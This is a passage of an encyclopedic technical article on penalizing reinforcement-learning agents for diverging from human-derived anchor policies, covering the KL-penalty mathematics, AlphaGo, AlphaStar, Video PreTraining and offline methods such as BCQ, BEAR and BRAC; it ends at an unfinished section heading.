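# Imitation of humans as an anchor for reinforcement learning and planning

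## What an anchor policy is and how the penalty works

An anchor policy is a model of behavior that an artificial agent is penalized for departing from. The model is usually built from records of what people did, such as chess moves, written text or the paths drivers took. The agent still tries to score well on its task, by learning or by search, but its designers subtract from the score an amount that grows as its behavior departs from the human model. Language-model researchers mostly use the term "reference policy", and *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives "anchor policy" as another name for it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses "anchor policy" for a human-derived policy that is worth staying near for its own sake, not only because it helps guide the search.

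### Policies, rewards, imitation and self-play

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number the agent receives for what it does, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the expected reward. A planner also aims to increase expected reward, but it does so at the moment of decision, by looking ahead from the current situation and choosing based on how much reward it estimates each option leads to.

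Behavioral cloning needs no reward. The designer records situations and the action a person took in each, then uses supervised learning to train a policy that gives those actions high probability. Most human anchors are imitation policies of this kind. On its own, a cloned policy is prone to compounding errors, which Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) describe in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*. A small mistake takes the agent into a situation that the demonstrations hardly cover, where its next prediction is worse, and the mistakes accumulate. The clone can improve only with more expert demonstrations. According to Jacob and colleagues, clones of expert play are much weaker than the experts in games that demand long planning.

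At the other extreme, self-play trains the agent against, or alongside, copies of itself and needs no human data. Programs trained in this way have matched or beaten human experts at chess, Go and poker, though often with moves that people find hard to understand. Playing unlike a human doesn't hurt the program in a two-player contest, but it matters at a four-way stop, an example that Jacob and colleagues use. A car that has learned who drives first by training with its own copies will meet drivers who follow a different custom. Anchoring tries to combine the strength of optimization with the compatibility with people that cloning provides.

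### The penalized objective and its solution

The penalty requires a measure of how far one policy is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an agent's policy π and an anchor τ in a single situation,

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a)/τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is the average, over the agent's own actions, of the logarithm of how much more probable the agent makes each action than the anchor does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The agent then maximizes

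J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ),

where r(a) is the reward and λ, the penalty strength, is the price of one nat in units of reward. Language-model papers usually write β for it.

Setting λ to zero reduces the objective to plain reward maximization. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a language model's optimal policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts that tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward would not prevent this, because variety does not increase the objective.

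With a positive λ the best policy has a simple formula. Since r(a) equals λ · log exp(r(a)/λ), the reward and the penalty merge into one sum:

J(π) = −λ · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / [τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)] ).

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, so divide each by their total, Z, and write π* for the result:

π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z.

The objective becomes J(π) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one.

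The formula is easiest to understand in terms of odds. If action b earns λ more reward than action a, the agent multiplies the anchor's odds of b over a by e, about 2.7. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the odds. If two actions have equal rewards, the agent keeps the anchor's odds between them, however small λ is. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the anchor as the prior and exp(r(a)/λ) as the evidence. The mathematics is much older than language models. Physicists know the exponential form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. The formula applies wherever the reward comes from. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), training on human preferences and training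 on automatically checkable answers share this objective, although the algorithms in use optimize approximations to it.

### An example with three actions

Suppose that people in some situation choose three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. People choose the least rewarding action most often, and a policy that copies them earns 0.5 on average.

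With λ = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.6, 0.3 · e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.739, which add up to 2.154. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the policy in the third row below.

| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected reward | KL(π‖τ) in nats | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| λ = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.52 |
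| λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.77 |

At λ = 10 the agent is hard to tell from a person. At λ = 0.1 it takes the best action more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the human data hardly matter. In the middle row, the expected reward has more than doubled, yet the agent still takes each of the three actions fairly often. Shifting further would not help, because all three actions now yield the same 0.77 when the penalty is counted action by action, as r(a) + λ · log(τ(a)/π(a)). The third action has a reward of 2 but loses 1.23 because the agent takes it much more often than people do. The first has no reward but gains 0.77 because the agent takes it less often than people do.

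The same reasoning gives a general bound on divergence. The anchor has no penalty, so the optimal policy's gain in reward over the anchor must be at least as large as its penalty. Its divergence is therefore at most the gain divided by λ. Jacob and colleagues prove a related result for their game-playing algorithm, that the long-run divergence is at most about D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the possible reward. This bound can be loose. Here D is 2, so the bound at λ = 1 is 2 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.30.

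### Sequences of actions

One way to extend the solution to tasks with many successive decisions is to treat a whole episode as a single large action. The best distribution over episodes is then the anchor's distribution multiplied by exp(R/λ), where R is the total reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this version by the argument above. A policy can achieve this distribution when the agent's choices fully determine the episode, as in writing a text. When chance also affects the episode, the agent cannot make lucky chance events more likely, so the solution has to be worked out for each situation the agent faces.

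Watson and colleagues give the recursion for that case, known as the soft Bellman equation. Let Q(s,a) be the immediate reward of action a in situation s plus the expected value of the situation that follows, discounted if the designer counts later rewards for less. The value of a situation is

V(s) = λ · log Σ τ(a|s) · exp( Q(s,a)/λ ),

and the policy is the one-step formula with Q in place of r. V is a softened maximum. It lies near the anchor's average when λ is large and near the best available Q when λ is small. In the three-action example it is the last column of the table.

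Because V includes future penalties, the anchor affects where the agent goes as well as what it does there. Suppose people turn left or right equally often at a fork. Left leads to a certain reward of 0.9, right leads to the three-action situation, and there is no discounting. With λ = 0.1, the value on the right is 1.77, and the agent nearly always turns right. With λ = 1, the value is only 0.77, because collecting the reward of 2 available there reliably would require the agent to depart too far from human behavior. The agent then turns right 47 percent of the time, slightly less often than people do.

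The divergence between the agent and the anchor over a whole episode equals the expected sum of their divergences at each step, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity for text, where each step is a token (a word or piece of a word). A divergence of 0.30 nats per step adds up to 30 nats over a hundred steps. That is an average log-ratio of 30, which corresponds to a factor of about ten trillion between an episode's probability under the agent and under the anchor.

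Training code does not always implement the penalty over whole sequences. Zhang and Ba compare two versions for language models. A sequence-level penalty counts a token's own divergence and that of every later token against it. A token-level penalty counts only the token's own divergence, so it does not discourage the model from steering into contexts where it will later diverge. They still recommend the token-level version for long reasoning tasks with reliable rewards, where they found the sequence-level version did not help. Programs also have to estimate the divergence from samples, since they cannot sum over all possible texts. Shah and colleagues show that one natural estimate, placed directly in the training loss, has a gradient that averages to zero, so it does not systematically move the model toward the anchor. When they subtracted the same estimate from the reward instead, the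 gradient was correct and training was stable.

### Penalties and budgets

Instead of fixing the penalty weight λ, a designer can maximize reward subject to a divergence of at most ε nats. A KL budget is a limit of this kind on the total divergence over an episode. The resulting policies belong to the same family as those produced by a fixed penalty. Watson and colleagues treat the two as variants of one problem, and *FERPO* (2026) shows the usual conversion, in which λ multiplies the difference between the actual divergence and the cap. The algorithm raises or lowers λ until the cap holds. In the three-action example, a budget of 0.30 nats gives the λ = 1 policy, and any budget above 2.30 nats has no effect, because always taking the best action diverges from the anchor by no more than that.

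A penalty and a budget have different effects when the rewards change. If all the rewards double and λ stays at 1, the divergence rises from 0.30 to 1.06 nats, because the penalty per nat stays the same while the rewards grow. Under a budget of 0.30 nats, the policy stays the same. So predicting how far a policy will move under a given penalty requires knowing the scale of the rewards. Stopping training when the divergence reaches a chosen value is an informal budget, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts as implicit KL regularization.

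Whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole episode also matters. Taking an action with certainty incurs a penalty of log(1/τ(a)) nats. Under a limit of 0.30 nats per step, the agent can therefore take an action with certainty only if the anchor gives it a probability of about 0.74 or more. A limit of 30 nats for a hundred-step episode has the same total, but the agent could copy people exactly for ninety-nine steps and use all 30 nats on the last, with an action that the anchor takes once in ten trillion times.

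### The two orders of the divergence

KL(π‖τ) averages over the agent's actions and becomes infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the anchor gives zero probability. KL(τ‖π) averages over the anchor's actions, so it becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to something the anchor does. *TMPO* (2026) sets out this asymmetry formally. For the λ = 0.1 policy in the table, KL(π‖τ) is 2.3 nats, while KL(τ‖π) is 12.7 nats because that agent almost never takes the most common human action.

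If we add to the example a fourth action that people never take and give it a reward of 3, an agent with a penalty on KL(π‖τ) never takes it either. The action's weight is zero times e³, and it would stay zero for any finite reward. With a penalty on KL(τ‖π), the optimum is instead π(a) = λτ(a)/(μ − r(a)) for the actions that people do take, where μ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With λ = 1, the agent still takes the three human actions, with probabilities 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, but it takes the fourth with probability 0.55.

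Neural networks usually give every action some probability, so true zeros are rare in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that with such an anchor the optimal policy also leaves every action possible. But an action with an anchor probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of about 13.8 · λ to become as likely as one that people nearly always take. This required advantage is only as sensible as the anchor's estimate of rare behavior, and cloned policies can be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment with continuous actions in which the researchers fixed a cloned policy's average action at a level that reached 60 percent of optimal performance and varied only its spread. As the spread shrank toward zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning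 slowed or failed.

KL(π‖τ) is preferred partly for convenience. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that it needs only samples from the agent's own policy, which an agent that learns by acting produces anyway, whereas KL(τ‖π) requires samples from the anchor. Behavioral cloning uses the opposite order, because fitting a policy to recorded actions minimizes the divergence from the data to the policy. When the anchor is uniform, penalizing KL(π‖τ) reduces to rewarding randomness, a common technique that *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) treats as a special case.

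Textbooks often call KL(π‖τ) "mode-seeking", meaning that the agent may settle on one of several common behaviors, and KL(τ‖π) "mode-covering". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that this distinction does not carry over well to penalized reward maximization, where the reward and λ also shape the optimum. With a small λ, both orders can produce a narrow policy. Experiments do not settle which order is better either. For mathematical reasoning with a small language model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with KL(π‖τ). *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports a clear advantage for the other order, but its reference was a makeshift distribution derived from the current policy, which would be a poor target for the model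 to match closely. Neither test used a model of human behavior as such. Jacob and colleagues did use one, with both orders in different games, and did not find the exact form critical.

### Why designers anchor to people

There are four common reasons for using an anchor. First, an agent's estimates of value are often wrong for actions far from the data, and an anchor fitted to those data keeps the agent near actions for which the estimates have some support. Second, the reward is usually a flawed proxy for what the designers want, and a policy that stays near the anchor has less room to exploit the flaws. Third, people follow conventions that self-play gives an agent no reason to adopt, so an agent that must deal with people does better if it starts from their conventions. Finally, many people trust ordinary human behavior to be reasonably safe and hope that an agent close to it will be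 safe as well.

These reasons don't always apply together, and they can require different anchors. To guard against bad value estimates, the anchor should match whoever produced the data, which could be an old robot controller. To help the agent follow conventions, it should model the particular people the agent will meet, and conventions would still matter if the reward and every value estimate were perfect. An agent that works alone needs no conventions but may have a badly flawed reward. Some conventions are also not especially safe, such as when all drivers exceed the speed limit. And an agent can match people closely enough on average to be an easy partner while its remaining divergence, like the thirty nats above, comes from a single action that hardly any person would take.

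## Human policies as search guides and starting points, 2016 to 2022

The practice of charging an agent for departing from default behavior comes from control theory, where the default had nothing to do with people. In the mid-2000s Bert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov separately studied systems that drift at random when nobody steers them. In Todorov's version the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays a cost q(x) for being in state x, plus the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from those of the uncontrolled system, p(x′|x), averaged over the controller's own transitions. Finding the best controller usually means solving a nonlinear equation, because the value of each state depends on a choice of the best action. But if v(x) is the lowest expected future cost from x, and z(x) = exp(−v(x)), the equation becomes

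z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) · z(x′).

This is linear in z, so standard linear algebra solves it. The best controller multiplies the uncontrolled probability of each next state by that state's z and rescales, which is the previous section's formula with the uncontrolled dynamics as the anchor. The shortcut works because the controller can change the transition probabilities directly, which most agents cannot do. Kappen worked in continuous time and showed how to estimate the best control by simulating the uncontrolled system many times and giving more weight to the better-scoring paths. Later work in reinforcement learning kept the penalty but replaced the uncontrolled dynamics with other defaults. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) lists uniform distributions and learned policies among the choices.

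Strong game-playing agents began using models of human play to narrow their search, a reason not among the four at the end of the previous section. A large game has far more lines of play than a program can try, and records of human games help identify the ones worth trying.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go offers about 250 legal moves per position, and a game lasts about 150 moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built its program AlphaGo, starting from imitation of human play. The team first trained a 13-layer network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million positions from games on an online server. The network predicted 57.0 percent of moves correctly on held-out positions, against 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. The team then trained a copy of it for a day by self-play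 against the copy's earlier versions. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no penalty for departing from human play. The improved copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the human-trained network.

AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game. At each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the probability that a policy network gives the move, and it shrinks as the search revisits the move (later researchers interpreted this rule as a KL penalty). AlphaGo played better when these probabilities came from the human-trained network than when they came from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, while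 reinforcement learning optimizes for the single best one. This fits the previous section's result that maximizing reward without a penalty puts all the probability on the top-scoring action. Concentrating probability this way does no harm to a player that moves without searching, but it is a defect in a search guide, because a good move with a tiny probability gets a tiny bonus and the search may never examine it.

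Self-play was more useful than human imitation for judging positions. AlphaGo performed better with a value network that predicted the winner of games between copies of the self-play policy than with one based on the human-trained policy.

The network trained on human games made AlphaGo much stronger. On a single machine, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,890 with this network and 2,077 with a simpler policy in its place. At that gap, the stronger side should win about 99 percent of games. The simpler policy relied on small local board patterns and resembled the one AlphaGo used for fast playouts, whose weights also came from human games. The comparison is therefore between a good and a crude predictor of moves, and does not measure the value of human data itself.

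A more accurate model of human play could be a worse guide for search. A larger network, with its predictions averaged over the eight rotations and reflections of the board, reached 57.0 percent accuracy, against 55.4 percent for the network AlphaGo used in its matches. The larger network won 69 percent of games against the match network when both played without search. With search, it won only 5 percent, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5. Human likeness was useful to the designers only as far as it helped AlphaGo win. The bonus also fades as visits accumulate during the search, so AlphaGo increasingly prefers the moves with the highest estimated value, whether or not people play them.

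AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human data. It started with the rules and random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). In a blog post quoted by Scientific American, Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind attributed the gain to a technique "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The new program also used one neural network instead of several, so the score alone does not show that removing the human data caused the gain. But DeepMind also trained a network of the new design on human games, and it predicted human moves better than the self-taught network but played worse.

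So in Go the human policy was a shortcut that more self-play made unnecessary. Go suits self-play unusually well. The program has the exact rules and can simulate as many games as its hardware allows. Even games between random players end with a winner, which provides a reward to learn from at the start.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build economies and armies in real time while each sees only part of the map, is much less favorable to learning by trial and error. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it experiments with aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more often, so reinforcement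 learning steers it back to ground units. Random experimentation is also very unlikely to produce the long, exact sequence of actions needed to build aircraft and use them well.

AlphaStar started from a policy cloned from recorded human games. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discouraged its action probabilities from differing from those of the cloned policy. This kept AlphaStar tied to human play throughout training and preserved many human ways of playing. AlphaGo's self-play network had also started from human play, but it was then free to move away from it. AlphaStar's developers also took summaries of strategies from the human games, such as a build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. In some training games, they gave AlphaStar one of these summaries and rewarded it for following it, which made the agent practice particular strategies. In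 others, it chose its own.

Vinyals and colleagues trained reduced versions of AlphaStar to measure what each use of human data contributed. They used one map and one pairing of the game's three races, and rated each version over 11,000 games.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloned policy, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
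| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategy summaries | 1,540 |

A program that never acts defines zero on this scale, and the easiest program built into the game has a rating of 418. The agent trained without human data was well below that. Reinforcement learning that started from the cloned agent, without the penalty, added only 84 points to the clone's rating. The penalty added another 380, enough to win about nine games in ten against the version without it. Most of the benefit of combining human data with reinforcement learning thus came from keeping the agent near human play while it learned. The rows are cumulative, so they do not include a test of the penalty on an agent that started from scratch. Training was also limited to 10¹⁰ steps, and a much longer run without human data might have done better.

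The complete system trained for 44 days and then played anonymously against people on the game's official online service. The cloned policy alone rated above 84 percent of ranked players, and the final agents rated above 99.8 percent. The researchers hoped the human data would help AlphaStar explore and also make it robust against the strategies people were likely to use. The second aim is an early form of the concern with human compatibility. But the ratings measure strength and don't show whether AlphaStar played like a human, since an agent can handle human strategies well without doing so.

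### Video PreTraining

The StarCraft researchers had records of every action that players took, but for most computer tasks there are only videos, which show the screen but not the keys pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, worked around this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools in an open world. They paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model that infers the action at each moment of a video. Inferring an action is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the model can use later frames as well as earlier ones. It identified key presses with 90.6 percent accuracy. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy on the labeled video by behavioral cloning.

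The agent was trained by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new Minecraft game, a task that usually takes practiced players more than twenty minutes. It received a reward for each item along the way, from logs to iron tools to diamonds, and acted twenty times a second with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Cutting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, so an agent that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. An agent that started reinforcement learning from random behavior earned almost no reward.

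The agent started from the cloned policy, with a KL penalty toward a frozen copy of it, and learned every step up to mining iron ore and building furnaces. It never learned to smelt the iron, probably because the cloned policy was too unlikely to try. The researchers then trained the clone further on videos of the opening minutes of the game and repeated the reinforcement learning from there. The resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. For people given the same goal, the figures were 57, 15 and 12 percent.

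Without the penalty, the same training stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The cloned policy had learned from people how to use furnaces and pickaxes, but those skills bring no reward until the agent has the materials. The agent was probably losing them while reinforcement learning improved its woodcutting. The penalty preserved them until they became useful.

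The order of the arguments in the KL divergence could matter for this purpose. If the agent π drops an action that the anchor τ takes 1 percent of the time, KL(π‖τ) rises by only about 0.01 nats, but KL(τ‖π) becomes infinite. The main texts on AlphaStar and VPT describe the penalty in words and do not specify the order.

An anchor can evidently be useful even if it performs the task poorly. The cloned Minecraft policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the hired players made 5.44. It helped because it gave a usable probability to behavior that random exploration would almost never produce.

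### Why demonstrations speed up learning

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes mathematically how demonstrations reduce the number of episodes of interaction an agent needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. The agent first clones an expert policy π_E from N recorded episodes, which contain no rewards. It then interacts with the environment and trains a policy π to maximize reward minus λ · KL(π‖τ), where τ is the clone and the divergence covers the whole episode.

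The argument begins with the expert's own score under the penalized objective, which is its reward minus λ · KL(π_E‖τ). Suppose the agent finds a policy that comes within ε_RL of the best penalized score. It then scores at least as well as the expert, less ε_RL. Its reward alone is at least as high as its penalized score, because the penalty only subtracts. If the expert's reward is within ε_E of the optimum, the agent's shortfall from the optimum is therefore at most

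ε_E + ε_RL + λ · KL(π_E‖τ).

The last term is the loss of reward from anchoring to an imperfect clone, and it shrinks with more demonstrations. With N demonstrations in an environment with S situations, A actions and H steps per episode, the divergence between expert and clone is at most on the order of SAH/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. More demonstrations therefore let the agent use a larger λ, on the order of Nε/(SAH), for the same loss of reward.

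A larger λ makes the learning problem easier. The paper's algorithm solves the penalized problem in about H⁵S²A/(λε) episodes, and substituting the permitted λ gives

H⁶S³A² / (Nε²).

Doubling the number of demonstrations, N, halves this bound. Without demonstrations, the number of episodes also grows as 1/ε², but without the reduction by a factor of N.

The result assumes that the environment has finitely many situations and actions, or that its rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It also assumes that a single fixed expert, whose reward is within ε/2 of the optimum, produced all the demonstrations independently. In the finite case, the clone must be computed by adding one to the count of every action, which gives every action a nonzero probability. If the expert passed through a situation ten times and had four actions available, an action it never took there still gets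 a probability of 1/14. The learning algorithm must also explore systematically by trying actions whose value is still uncertain.

AlphaStar and VPT satisfy few of these conditions. Their data came from many players of mixed ability, and they used neural networks with no such guarantees. The penalty that the theorem permits exceeds ε only when N is larger than about SAH. In StarCraft, A alone is about 10²⁶, so the bound is of no quantitative use there. It does support the general pattern in their results that an agent kept near competent behavior has less to explore.

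A weak demonstrator also weakens the guarantee, because the bound includes all of ε_E. Rana and colleagues describe how this problem arises in robotics, where a KL penalty toward a poor controller can keep an agent from reaching the best behavior. Some researchers relax the penalty as training proceeds, but a suitable rate is hard to choose.

The mathematics does not require the expert to be human. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* notes that the guarantee could extend to any prior policy that is close enough to a near-optimal one, so a good hand-written controller or an older program could replace the clone. The penalty limits how far the final policy can move from its anchor, but the theorem uses this limit only to reduce the number of trials, and its conclusion is only about reward.

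## Learning from recorded data without leaving it, from 2018

AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent started from recorded human behavior but then practiced, so they could find out what new actions led to. Offline reinforcement learning allows no practice. The agent has to learn the best policy it can from a fixed set of records, each consisting of a situation s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next situation s′. The method suits tasks where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in medicine and robotics, and tasks with years of existing logs, such as recommending products. The behavior policy is the rule that produced the records, which may come from people, an older program or a mixture. This policy is the natural anchor here, because the records contain evidence only about the actions it took.

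### Why value estimates fail on unseen actions

Most of the algorithms in this section train two networks. The critic, Q(s,a), estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. The actor is the policy, which the algorithm adjusts toward actions with high estimates. For each record, the training target for Q(s,a) is

r + γ · Q(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action the current policy would take next and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. The critic therefore learns partly from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. The records contain the situation s′, but they may not contain the action a′ there, and then nothing in the data corrects the estimate Q(s′,a′).

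Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it takes, γ is 0.9, and the recorded data contains only steps. Stepping forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A lunge would make the robot fall and earn nothing, but the critic's estimate for a lunge happens to be 2 points higher than for a step. The policy switches to lunging, so the next target for a step is 1 + 0.9 · 12 = 11.8. Neural networks generalize between similar actions, so the estimate for a lunge also rises, to 13.8 if the gap stays at 2, and the next target for a step is 13.4. The estimates eventually settle at 28 for a step and 30 for a lunge, although the true values are 10 and 0. If the estimate for a lunge is instead always 20 percent higher than for a step, the estimates never settle, because each update multiplies the old value by 0.9 · 1.2 = 1.08 before adding the reward. The estimate for a step passes 1,000 after 50 updates.

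An agent that can practice can correct an overestimate by trying the action and failing, but an agent that learns only from records cannot. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents learned simultaneously with the same algorithm from the same growing set of records, but only one acted and produced the records. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million records of an expert's behavior. It soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

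Besides missing actions, randomness in outcomes can cause errors, because a few records can misrepresent what usually follows an action. Errors can also arise because the critic fits situations that are common in the records most closely, while the new policy may spend its time in others.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard algorithm on expert records of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The resulting policy earned negative total reward while its value estimates were large and positive, and larger datasets did not correct this. Standard algorithms often did well on records of random behavior, because such records include almost every action. Skilled demonstrations can be harder to learn from than random behavior because they contain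 no mistakes to teach the critic what to avoid.

### Restricting the actions and penalizing divergence

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQ, which limits the actions the agent considers. They first train a generative model G to produce actions like those in the records. In each situation the agent draws n candidates a₁, …, aₙ from G(s), and a further network adjusts each by a small correction ξ, of at most Φ in either direction. The policy is

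π(s) = the adjusted candidate aᵢ + ξ(s,aᵢ) with the highest Q.

BCQ is close to behavioral cloning when it uses one candidate and no correction. It becomes ordinary Q-learning, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, when it uses very many candidates and large corrections. If G produces a lunge once in a thousand draws, a lunge appears among ten candidates about 1 percent of the time. The training target also uses two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate, since both critics are unlikely to overestimate an action by the same amount.

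For environments with finitely many situations and no randomness, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simple form of BCQ does at least as well as the behavior policy from any recorded situation. On simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behavior policy in every task, though plain cloning did best on clean expert data. One task used 100,000 records from an expert whose actions were replaced with random ones 30 percent of the time and had noise added otherwise. BCQ far outperformed this noisy demonstrator. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a discrete-action version of BCQ on Atari games. Existing algorithms did worse than the behavior policy, and BCQ did best.

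Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ too restrictive. If the behavior policy acts almost at random, an agent that has to resemble it will too, even when the records contain enough information to learn something much better. They argued that the agent only needs to avoid actions the behavior policy practically never took, and should be free to choose among the rest. Their theoretical bound on lost reward has one part that grows as the permitted policies move further from the data and another that shrinks as the permitted set includes better policies. The bound multiplies errors in the value updates by γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so even small errors on rare actions could matter.

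Their algorithm, BEAR, maximizes Q while keeping a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, below a threshold:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] − 2 · E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y′)].

Here E is an average, x and x′ are actions drawn from the agent's policy, y and y′ are drawn from the behavior policy, and k measures how similar two actions are. The formula needs only samples, not probabilities. With a few samples, its value depends mostly on whether the agent's actions fall in the range of the recorded ones. On a million records from a half-trained agent, BEAR outperformed BCQ, which often did no better than cloning. Replacing MMD with a KL divergence made the results worse, even after Kumar and colleagues tuned the KL version by hand.

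*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) tested whether such choices matter. The framework, BRAC, first clones the behavior policy to obtain an anchor τ and then penalizes a divergence D from it in one or both of two places. The critic's target becomes

r + γ · [ Q(s′,a′) − λ · D(π,τ) at s′ ],

and the actor maximizes the average of Q(s,a) − λ · D(π,τ) at s. Penalizing both makes the agent take future divergence into account, as in the earlier example of the fork. Penalizing only the actor counts the divergence of the present action alone.

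A penalty on KL(π‖τ) in both places nearly removes the error in the robot example. Suppose the clone gives a lunge a probability of 0.001 and λ is 1. If the critic overrates a lunge by 2, the estimate for a step settles at 10.06 instead of 28, and the agent lunges less than 1 percent of the time. But if the critic overrates it by 10, the estimate settles at 38, and the agent lunges 96 percent of the time. The anchor protects against errors up to a size that depends on λ and on how rare the action is. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that value estimates can diverge even when the actor's update includes a penalty. It adds a second penalty, on the critic's gradients, and reports scores 40 to 87 percent above those of earlier methods of this kind.

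Wu and colleagues trained agents on 20 datasets of a million records each. They made the datasets by taking a partly trained agent for each of four simulated robots and adding five kinds or levels of noise to its behavior. They compared MMD, the Wasserstein distance (which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other) and two ways of estimating KL(π‖τ). None was consistently better than the others, and all produced policies much better than the behavior policy. A penalty in both places did slightly better than one on the actor alone, but was more sensitive to its settings. A fixed λ modestly outperformed BEAR's method of adjusting the weight to meet a threshold, which the agent almost never met in practice.

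The penalty strength and the actor's learning rate had much larger effects. When Wu and colleagues ran the KL penalty with settings tuned for MMD, KL looked worse, but the difference disappeared when they tuned each separately. That may explain part of their disagreement with Kumar and colleagues, though Kumar and colleagues had also tuned their KL version. Wu and colleagues suggest another reason it mattered little whether the policy stayed within the range of recorded actions or matched their frequencies. In these environments, noise in the behavior policy takes the robot into many situations, and the data contain few different actions for each. They expect the distinction to matter more where the same situation recurs often.

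All these results involved choosing settings by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a designer with only recorded data cannot do. Wu and colleagues checked whether the critic's estimates could replace that test and found that they predicted performance poorly.

### Cloning the better actions

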